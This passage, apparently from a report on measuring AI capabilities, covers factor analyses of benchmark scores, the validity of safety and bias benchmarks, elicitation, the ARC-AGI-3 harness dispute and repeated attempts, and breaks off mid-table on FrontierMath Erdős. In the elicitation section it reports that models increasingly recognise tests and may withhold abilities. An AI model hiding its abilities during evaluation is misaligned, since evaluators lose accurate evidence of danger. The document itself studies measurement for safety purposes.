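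A single number leaves out specialisation, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index value predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score on the index even if it is very capable in its own field. This is a serious gap for dangerous competence, since a model trained mainly on biology might score low and still greatly help someone make a pathogen. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* partly addresses the problem by estimating capability within one field while keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general index.

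### The general factor

The index assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's ability, and factor analysis can test this assumption. Psychologists since Charles Spearman in 1904 have found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many attribute this to general intelligence. In language models, the general factor is the single dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in benchmark scores.

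In 2024, Ilić and Gignac looked for latent abilities in scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of results for open models. According to Kearns, they started with 3,862 models and removed redundant ones until 591 were left. They first assigned the tests to abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognition, the starting point Freiesleben recommends for benchmark authors, but could not get an acceptable fit. They did get one with a single factor for reading, writing and subject knowledge combined, plus a general factor that loaded heavily on every test. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores.

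Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found an even stronger general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

Other tests and methods give other answers. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks, including summarising, dialogue and ethical judgement, and found eight factors. They used a rule that tends to keep more factors than parallel analysis does. They also favoured solutions in which each factor affects only a few tasks. Such solutions divide any general factor among the others, so finding eight factors doesn't rule out a general factor.

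A general factor also reflects only the abilities its tests measure. Haznitrama and colleagues gave some models a picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic test of human reasoning in which the subject completes a pattern. The models' scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. The group of models was very small, but the result suggests that scores on ten popular benchmarks can be strongly correlated with each other without measuring an ability that psychologists consider central.

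### Kearns's correction for scale

Unlike people, language models have a known size, the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the network, and larger models do better on most tests. Kearns suspected that the general factor was largely a stand-in for size. He analysed how 4,395 models from a later version of the same leaderboard scored on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. Ordinary factor analysis gave a dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, and the logarithm of parameter count accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. The corresponding figure in Ilić and Gignac's sample was 25%.

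Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, builds size into the equations:

$$f_j = w \log n_j + u_j, \qquad x'_j = L f_j + e_j$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of parameters in language model $j$, $w$ is the effect of size on each ability, and $u_j$ is the part of the abilities that size doesn't predict. The scores $x'_j$ are log-odds adjusted for guessing, so a linear relationship in the equation corresponds to an S-shaped curve in the original scores. Size affects the abilities, which in turn affect the scores.

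In this version the dominant factor disappeared and several smaller ones took its place. One, for simple counting and parsing, increased even among small models, while another, for tasks with many steps, was mostly present in the largest. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by scale. His own comparisons suggest a different explanation:

| Equations used | Shared variance of the largest factors |
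|---|---|
| Straight line, without size | 72%, 16% |
| S-shaped curve, without size | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| S-shaped curve, with size | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The dominant factor split into separate factors when Kearns replaced the straight line with a curve, before he added model size. Adding size improved two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity, but it left the split almost unchanged. The split doesn't rule out a general ability, because his equations allow the factors to correlate, and a broader ability could underlie them all.

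He also tested how well the estimated abilities predict scores on a new task. He withheld one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He then fitted the relationship between those abilities and the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld task, and used it to predict the top 20%. The average squared error, in log-odds, was 1.156. A method by Ruan and colleagues, which compresses the scores without separating out the error specific to each test, had an error of 1.473, and predictions from model size alone had an error of 3.561.

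The advantage of Kearns's method over the rival method could easily be chance ($p = 0.637$). It won on 12 of the 19 tasks, and it would win at least that many about 18% of the time if each method were equally likely to win each task. One task, which involves working out when a person could have done something, accounts for 70% of the difference between the averages. The advantage of both methods over parameter count alone is much more reliable, since it remains large without that task. Test scores therefore contain a good deal of information about ability that parameter count does not.

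### One ability or a common cause

A general factor can appear even when there is no general ability. If coding and geography were unrelated skills, but each had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of model size, scores on the two would have a correlation of 0.64 only because larger models would be better at both. With more skills of this kind, factor analysis would find a strong general factor that reflected only model size. A developer could still train a small model to be excellent at geography without improving its coding.

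A rough check using Kearns's data shows that parameter count alone cannot be producing the general factor. Parameter count accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores on his tasks. If two tasks at the top of that range had only parameter count in common, their scores would have a correlation of about 0.52. The average correlation between his tasks was 0.64, and it fell only to 0.48 when he removed the part of each score that parameter count predicted.

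However, parameter count is only one part of scale. Developers also vary the amount and quality of training data, and newer models tend to do better on nearly everything. Any of these differences could raise all the scores together and account for much of the remaining 0.48.

A correlation between the factor and model size is also not evidence against a general ability. If large models are more able in general because they are large, the factor should track size, and subtracting the effect of size removes part of the ability. Subtracting the effect of schooling from people's arithmetic scores would likewise remove real differences in arithmetic. Kearns's correction for size is useful for measuring how models differ from what their size would predict, but an assessment of danger requires the uncorrected ability, because a skill is just as dangerous when it results from a model's size.

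Settling the matter would take experiments, such as training models of equal size on different data and seeing whether tests unrelated to the added data also improve. Kearns acknowledges that his purely observational data cannot support causal claims. The evidence so far suggests that scores on ordinary benchmarks share a large common component, whose origin is uncertain, but that models also specialise. Hofmann and colleagues, for example, got worse results when they estimated a single ability across six benchmarks than when they estimated a separate ability for each. A general score is therefore a reasonable first guess at a typical model's biology skills, but a poor one for a model trained specially in biology.

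### Why thousands of models are fewer than they seem

Many models on a public leaderboard are variants of one another, because anyone can take an open model, train it a little further and submit the result. These variants share most of their training, so their scores are not independent. If 4,400 models fell into 100 families of 44, with half the variance in scores lying between families, they would give only as much information about the average score as about 196 unrelated models. A standard significance test that treats all 4,400 as independent will give p-values that are far too small, and a family with hundreds of variants can skew the loadings toward its own pattern of strengths. Predictions will also look too accurate if a model in the test set has close relatives in the data used for fitting.

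Ilić and Gignac partly addressed this by reducing their sample from 3,862 models to 591. Kearns dropped only models with incomplete results. He notes, though, that language models are an odd population for statistics in other ways, since companies may release only the models that did well in private tests, and the population changes quickly.

Correlations between test scores also depend on the range of models sampled. A sample that runs from tiny models to very large ones will show strong correlations, because the tiny ones fail at almost everything. A correlation of 0.8 across such a sample would drop to about 0.55 in a group whose scores on one of the tests varied half as much. The leading models are a similarly narrow group. In the estimates of Ho and colleagues, the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 were 1.05 units apart. A general factor that separates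 weak models from strong ones may be little help in judging which of two leading models is better at virology.

### Why a good fit does not name the factor

Fit statistics measure how closely the equations reproduce the correlations between tests, but they do not indicate what the factors are. Kearns tried four versions of the equations, and all four fitted acceptably by the usual standards, including the one with a single dominant factor and those with three large factors.

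When there is more than one factor, the loadings are never unique. An analyst who has found a factor for algebra and a factor for reading can replace them with their sum ("overall ability") and their difference ("algebra rather than reading"), adjust the loadings to match, and get exactly the same predicted scores, so there is no basis in the data for preferring either pair. Analysts usually choose the version that is easiest to interpret, which is sensible but is not evidence that the abilities exist in that form.

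People, or lately language models, name the factors by looking at which tests have the highest loadings on them. Maimon and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 propose labels such as "precision and fidelity" for their eight factors, and say that these are only descriptions. In an earlier analysis of 29 models, Burnell and colleagues named one factor "comprehension". According to Kearns, that factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, so "size" would also have been a defensible name.

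A shared test format can also look like a shared ability. All 19 of Kearns's tasks were multiple-choice, and the software counted the letter to which a model gave the highest probability as its answer. Skill at multiple-choice questions would raise scores on every task, and the factor analysis would fit just as well as if the cause were reasoning. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to give the models the same problems in another format, such as written answers.

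## Whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are named for

Two benchmarks can rank models alike because they measure the same ability or because they share a format. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod test to distinguish these explanations. A researcher measures each of at least two abilities ("traits") with each of at least two kinds of test ("methods") and compares the correlations between the scores.

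### A worked example

Suppose researchers test many language models on knowledge and on reasoning, first with multiple-choice questions and then with written answers. The correlations below are invented.

| | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, written | Reasoning, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.85 | | | |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 0.45 | 0.85 | | |
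| Knowledge, written | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.85 | |
| Reasoning, written | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

Each 0.85 is a test's reliability, meaning its correlation with a repeat of itself, and nothing else in the table should be higher. The 0.70s are correlations between tests of the same ability in two formats, so they are the evidence of convergent validity. The 0.45s are correlations between tests of different abilities in the same format, and the 0.30s are between tests that share neither ability nor format. For discriminant validity, the 0.45s and 0.30s should be clearly below 0.70. The gap between 0.45 and 0.30 is the effect of format.

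These figures would result if 70% of the variance in each score came from ability, 15% from format and 15% from chance, and if the two abilities correlated at 0.43. If only 30% came from ability and 55% from format, two knowledge tests in different formats would correlate at 0.30, while knowledge and reasoning tests in the same format would correlate at 0.68. The names "knowledge" and "reasoning" would then be misleading, because the scores would mostly reflect how well a model handles each format.

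Sound benchmarks can also fail the test when the abilities they measure are different but improve together. If knowledge and reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 among the models tested, then even with the original 70% and 15%, a knowledge test and a reasoning test in different formats would have a correlation of about 0.67, almost the same as for two knowledge tests.

### Safety labels

Nobody designed existing benchmarks to fill a grid like this one, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the test in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks under eleven labels, four for capabilities such as reasoning and seven for safety concepts such as bias. They dropped eight benchmarks whose model rankings they couldn't trust, then calculated how similarly each pair of the remaining 48 ranked the models.

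Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Among those labelled refusal, bias or safety detection, many correlations were close to zero or negative, so a model could rank high on one benchmark and low on another with the same label. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety, and the gap was wider (0.38) among models released since October 2024.

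Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, help to explain the disagreement. They estimated each model's ability separately on eight safety benchmarks and ran a factor analysis on the results for 134 models. A single factor accounted for only 47% of the variance, and three accounted for 77%. They named the first factor refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests whose results correlate at 0.89, are at one end. OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, is at the other end, and models do well on it by answering. A developer can therefore raise a model's refusal scores just by making it refuse more of everything.

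Five of the eight benchmarks are meant to test whether models refuse harmful requests, but they are spread over all three factors. Three are on the strictness factor, Do-Not-Answer shares a factor with a test of truthfulness, and AdvBench shares one with a test of harm in medical contexts. The exact number of factors is uncertain, because eight benchmarks are few for such an analysis and one version of the rule for counting factors kept only two, but the refusal benchmarks clearly measure more than one thing.

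Weak agreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues point out that safety may depend on the task, the user and the moral standard in a way that reasoning doesn't. They also note that some sound measures combine parts that need not correlate, such as the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's health. Desai and colleagues also chose the labels themselves, because many benchmark papers describe their aims too vaguely to compare. Still, the correlations are too weak for one refusal score to substitute for another.

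### The effect of format

Bias benchmarks come closest to fitting Campbell and Fiske's grid, because several have separate scores for gender and race. If they measured gender bias and racial bias, two gender scores from different benchmarks should agree better than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the reverse, with an average correlation 0.72 higher between scores from the same benchmark than between scores for the same group of people on different benchmarks. This is strong evidence that the labels "gender bias" and "racial bias" are inaccurate, although scores from the same benchmark may agree partly because they share a concept of bias as well as a format.

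Desai and colleagues estimated how much a shared label (reasoning, comprehension or refusal) and a shared scoring format each add to the correlation between two benchmarks. They compared three formats: multiple-choice questions, short answers that must match a key, and longer answers graded by another language model. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for the label. When they grouped the benchmarks only by whether a model graded the answers, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of the label disappeared.

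These coefficients probably overstate the effect of format. None of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks in the comparison used a model as judge, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks did, so the calculation can hardly distinguish the effect of having a judge from the difference between refusing and reasoning. The exception, a multiple-choice version of the refusal benchmark SG-Bench, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests. A format effect would produce that result, but this is only one benchmark, and choosing the safer of two options may be a different skill from declining a request. The individual answers are also some evidence against a format effect. When Desai and colleagues paired this benchmark with either of two reasoning tests, two separate abilities predicted the answers better than one shared ability.

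Scoring method may also explain the third factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, which they call contextual harm. The two benchmarks that define it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only two of the eight that grade answers by searching for fixed strings of text, so the factor might reflect whether models word their refusals in the expected way. Researchers could test this by regrading the same answers with a model as judge and checking whether scores on the two benchmarks still correlate.

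Sometimes the required answer format alone determines the score. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 1,000 questions from bAbI, a set of simple puzzles about stories. They told the models to answer with a single word, but 52 of the questions ask for a two-step route, such as "west north", so a model that followed the instruction could not answer them correctly. Forty-seven of the models scored zero on all 52. Desai and colleagues excluded bAbI after noticing that it ranked three models differently from an earlier study, which had shown the models worked examples first.

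### A bias test that rewards reasoning

BBQ is a widely used benchmark for social bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The options are "John", "Maria" and "not answerable". The correct answer is "not answerable" because the passage contains no information about strength. A model might answer "John" because it assumes men are stronger, or because it fails to recognize that the passage doesn't contain the answer.

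Suppose that model A notices this in 95% of such questions, and in the rest it picks the stereotypical answer four times out of five. Model B notices in only 60% and otherwise picks either person equally often. Their answers would be:

| | Correct | Stereotypical | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Model B | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Model A looks far less biased than the other model when judged by accuracy, although only model A favours the stereotype. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers report accuracy more often. Desai and colleagues checked eleven recent model releases and found that BBQ accuracy was the only bias result reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two reported for Claude Opus 4.6.

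The rankings fit this explanation. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). An earlier factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues also grouped BBQ with reasoning.

Greater knowledge can worsen a model's score on a bias benchmark. One part of the DecodingTrust benchmark asks models to predict from a person's race, gender, age and education whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and penalises differences between groups. A model with more knowledge of real income inequalities may show larger differences and so score worse. Model rankings on this test were more closely related to rankings on knowledge benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks.

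*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and co-authors, reported that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a general capability score, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. In the newer data, rankings on the benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour also correlate with capability, somewhat more closely than with other safety concepts. The difference is small, about 0.04 in average correlation. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability is negative, so more capable models tend to score worse.

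### Capability labels

Capability benchmarks have the opposite problem from safety benchmarks, because their rankings of models are too similar. Excluding summarisation, two capability benchmarks with different labels ranked models as similarly, on average, as two with the same label. Rankings on a reasoning benchmark were therefore no more similar to rankings on other reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on knowledge benchmarks.

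Desai and colleagues checked this on individual questions with an item response model. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared predictions based on one shared ability with those based on two separate abilities, using a measure of accuracy that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. For a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, using separate abilities improved accuracy by an average of 0.011. For two reasoning benchmarks the improvement was 0.016, so "reasoning" and "knowledge" were no easier to separate than two versions of "reasoning". The method did separate refusal from over-refusal, with an improvement of 0.062, but this was an easy case because scores on the two move in opposite directions, which a single ability can't represent.

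Reasoning and knowledge may still be different abilities despite this result. Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor, and they acknowledge that it may drive performance on many benchmarks at once. The wide range of model sizes, from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters where published, would also raise the correlations. The labels may be accurate but of little use for telling which of these models is better at which skill.

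If a benchmark measures the ability it is named for, its scores should at least best predict performance on other tasks that need that ability. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested this for common sense. They gave 23 open models four well-known benchmarks, covering physical objects, social situations, everyday events and ambiguous pronouns, and eight other tasks that need similar unstated knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request. Benchmark scores predicted performance well on two of the eight tasks, one about characters with false beliefs and one about physical changes in a story. For the other tasks, the results were weak or depended on the measure of success.

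Overall, benchmarks also predicted tasks from their own domain less well than tasks from other domains, so a social benchmark was not reliably the best guide to social tasks. Format can't easily explain the failures, since Gevers and Daelemans scored everything by the probability a model assigned to each answer option, and a shared scoring method should raise correlations. They suspect the benchmarks predicted the two successful tasks partly because those tasks most resemble the benchmarks in form.

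It is less clear whether the benchmarks measure anything specific to common sense. When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on unrelated tests, no correlation remained significant, but 23 models are too few for so many controls. In a second test, they predicted the results of one model family from the other five. Predictions of accuracy on the false-belief task that used only size and unrelated scores were worse than assuming that every model was average, with an R-squared of −0.28. Adding the commonsense scores raised R-squared to 0.48 on that task, and from 0.04 to 0.45 on the story task. Commonsense scores therefore help to predict results on a few tasks, but the name "common sense" implies a much broader ability.

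Repairing the questions made no consistent difference. Gevers and Daelemans also tried a cleaned-up or reworded version of each benchmark, and most ranked the models much as the original did. The clearest change was in WinoGrande, the pronoun benchmark, whose correlation with the false-belief task fell from 0.88 to 0.35 in the paraphrased version. The tasks are small, with as few as 31 questions, and the models are well behind today's leading ones, so the exact correlations may not carry over. Still, removing faulty questions is not enough to make a score a better measure of the ability the benchmark is named for.

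### Whether economic benchmarks add an ability

Newer benchmarks are meant to measure paid work rather than knowledge or reasoning. If they measure a separate ability, a buyer or regulator should look at their scores separately. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested whether they do, using scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same set of benchmarks on many models. The data included 96 model configurations (each a model at one setting of reasoning effort) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the twelve were economic. One compares the quality of professional work, and the other three give models tasks in a computer terminal, in banking and in customer service.

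Zhu first looked for a separate factor for the economic benchmarks and didn't find one. The first factor was so dominant that parallel analysis, the rule Zhu had chosen in advance, kept only that one, even after an adjustment for release date. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks loaded together on one of them. But a broad knowledge test also loaded highly on that factor (0.69), and the factor was strongly correlated with one of the other two.

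In the second test, Zhu withheld one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, first using only their average and then using three factors. The average alone explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the squared error by 0.037, or about a sixth (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.055).

These results are compatible because the two tests require very different amounts of evidence. With twelve benchmarks, each scaled to a variance of 1, the total variance is 12. The largest dimension accounted for 9.53 of it before the date adjustment, which left 2.47 for the other eleven. The rule would keep a second factor only if it accounted for more than 1.57, nearly two-thirds of what was left. The second dimension accounted for only 0.91, but that is about four times the average for those eleven,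 so it could easily contain information that improves a forecast slightly.

The three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than the average did, by 0.048, so a single number leaves out information about the whole set, not only about the economic benchmarks. The prediction also doesn't show that the economic benchmarks add anything of their own, because the eleven predictors for each one always included the other three. Zhu notes that showing this would require withholding all four economic benchmarks at once, or using an outcome from outside the leaderboard.

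Using three factors improved predictions only with the two linear methods, which predict a score as a weighted sum of the inputs. With two tree-based methods, which sort models into groups by a series of cut-offs, three factors did worse than the average, raising the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. Trees approximate a straight line by a series of steps, and 96 configurations provide little data for placing the steps, especially with three inputs instead of one. Trees were less accurate than the linear methods even with the average alone, so it is reasonable to give the linear result more weight. But Zhu had not specified the method in advance, and the losses with trees were about five or six times the gain, so the case for several dimensions depends on the relationship being roughly linear.

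### Tests labelled "dangerous capability"

A test of dangerous capability can be mislabelled in all these ways. An example is WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Desai and colleagues grouped it with a test of sycophancy under "unsafe behaviour", although it tests knowledge rather than a tendency. They also counted refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions. If it had answered 80% of the others correctly, it would have scored about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Evaluators should therefore report refusals separately from errors.

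An evaluator could run a multitrait-multimethod test by testing models on virology and an unrelated subject of similar difficulty, such as contract law, using both multiple-choice questions and written problems for each. If models' multiple-choice virology scores agreed better with their multiple-choice law scores than with their written virology scores, the evaluator should not call the result a measure of virology. The comparison need not require much new testing. Desai and colleagues have published their models' answers, so the developer of a new test could run it on some of the same models and see which existing benchmarks give similar results.

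A strong correlation with general capability counts against BBQ accuracy as a measure of bias, because a model can reason well and still be biased. It doesn't count against a danger test in the same way, since hazardous knowledge should be expected to increase as models become more capable. But a danger test with this correlation adds little information to a general capability index, except about specialised models. An evaluator has to include some of those models in the sample to find out whether the test detects them.

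Even a "dangerous capability" test that passes these checks is evidence only of capability, not of danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or solely on the proportion of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those justify the levels by anything firmer than the judgement of the benchmark's authors or a language model. Two models with the same pass rate could therefore differ greatly in how much they would help someone make a pathogen, depending on which questions they got right. Correlations between benchmarks can't reveal this difference.

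## Why a score can understate what a model can do

A benchmark can measure the right ability and still underestimate it. Solving a problem shows that a model can do so with the tools and time the testers allowed, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been given unclear instructions, too little time or no way to check its work. Elicitation is evaluators' term for the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training that bring out what a model can do.

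### The lower-bound argument

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. Let $S(x)$ be a model's expected score with set-up $x$, meaning one particular combination of prompt, tools, budget and so on. Let $C(R)$ be the best expected score that anyone could get from the same model with resources $R$. For every set-up that those resources can pay for,

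$$S(x) \le C(R)$$

Testers observe a model's score, but to judge danger they need to know what the model can do, and the difference can be large. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. Project Naptime then ran the same model in a different harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. The model exploited 71% of those flaws on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

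Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can pick up a missing skill while it works, from examples or documents in its context. A model that narrowly fails a test of every step in an attack might therefore still be able to carry out the attack.

When evaluators fail to find a capability, that can be strong evidence that the model lacks it, but only if they know how reliable their elicitation is. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a model can do some dangerous task, and their elicitation would reveal the ability nine times out of ten if it were there. If the model fails, the chance drops to about 4%. If their elicitation would reveal the ability only half the time, the chance drops to about 18%. Barnett and Thiergart therefore go too far in holding that a failure to find a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. They are right, though, that such a failure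 can't prove the capability is absent, and that nobody has a principled way to find out how reliable elicitation is.

A score is a reliable lower bound on what a model can do only if the model had not seen the answers in training and did not cheat, and the bound applies only to tasks like those in the test.

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse. To judge whether attackers could misuse a model, evaluators need only be better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses; they don't have to find everything the model can do. That is plausible against amateurs but much less so against a state. Evaluators can gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training or by training the model further on the dangerous task, but they lose it if the developer publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters) or somebody steals them.

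The exception doesn't cover a system that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognises a test may withhold an ability, and failing the test is then no evidence that it lacks that ability.

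### The resources behind a score

The prompt is the easiest thing to get wrong, as with the one-word instruction that made some of bAbI's puzzles impossible.

Tools can add a great deal to what a model can do. When ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write and run code while playing unfamiliar games, the model built its own software for each one. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a route-finder, then added rules for combat and a program to predict the guards' patrols. But more tools don't always help. In a test on OEIS Open, an earlier benchmark of unsolved mathematical conjectures, the success rate did not rise when either a more elaborate agent program or an offline library of mathematics papers was added to a simple set-up.

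A model can also perform better when it uses more computing power to answer. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains on complex reasoning tasks when models generate intermediate steps before answering. They also find that progress increasingly comes from techniques applied after initial training. A score measured at release can therefore become too low as people train the model further, which anyone can do if its weights are public.

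When testers count refusals as errors, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model refuses 40% of the questions and gets 75% of the rest right, it scores 45%, but its real success rate could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, depending on how many of the refused questions it could have answered correctly. Testing a version without safety training would narrow that range.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

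ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, the number of human actions is divided by the number of model actions, and the result is squared and capped at 100%. A model that finishes a level in 100 actions when a person takes 10 gets 1%.

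ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on the day the model launched in September 2026, gives two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The first comes from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The second comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories (compaction).

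| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost in dollars | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 49,791 | 96.7% | 23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 38,166 | 98.0% | 21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 48,090 | 98.4% | 19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 40,705 | 99.9% | 18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 37,317 | 98.4% | 18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 26,098 | 98.6% | 17,332 |

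The headline scores come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness, a gap of 36 points. At high effort, the gap was 45 points. The effort level made a large difference to scores in the Standard harness but almost none in the Provider Adapter harness. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort level, so better elicitation doesn't always require a bigger budget.

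Because of the squaring, a score of 62.7% can come from very different results. A model would get it by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline. If all levels counted equally, a model would also get it by matching the baseline on just under two-thirds of the levels and failing the rest. The score alone doesn't show which description is closer to Astra's performance.

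The dispute over which harness to use began before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that tests rarely measure a model in isolation, and recommends testing with the settings its own products use.

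ARC Prize argues for the Standard harness on the grounds that it measures every model under the same conditions, and that a truly general intelligence should succeed under them. ARC Prize also wants to measure the model's intelligence separately from that of the people who build software around it. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

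François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, has since accepted part of OpenAI's argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, if testers report them and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

Both scores depend on the harness as well as the model. The Standard score is better for comparing models, though a shared harness can still favour some of them, because a model trained to keep its reasoning loses more when the harness discards it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%,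 which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

The higher score is more relevant for judging danger, because the Provider Adapter uses documented features that any developer can call. Even a harness that Chollet would exclude matters here, since attackers can build one for their own purpose. According to The Next Web, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% but cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

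### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. A benchmark that allows one attempt would record 5%.

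The formula is often too optimistic, because tasks differ in difficulty. Each column below describes a model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts on average:

| Attempts at each task | Every task has a 5% chance | Half have a 10% chance, half have none | One in twenty is certain, the rest have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 5% |

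Testers can't tell these models apart if they run each task only once. They have to repeat each task, estimate the chance of success on it, and only then average the results.

Repeated attempts at a task may not be independent. A model that makes the same mistake every time gains nothing from repetition, while one that keeps notes on its failures may do better on later attempts. Extra attempts are also useful only to someone who can recognise a success. A hacker usually knows when a break-in has worked, although failed attempts may alert the defenders. A novice growing a virus might wait weeks to find out whether it worked.

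### FrontierMath Erdős

The best recent data on repeated attempts come from mathematics, where software can check proofs. FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. It has one attempt at each, with a limit of 300 dollars and 72 hours of working time, and no internet access.

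GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varied set-ups. Counting all the attempts, Astra solved five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 405 and 1,384 |
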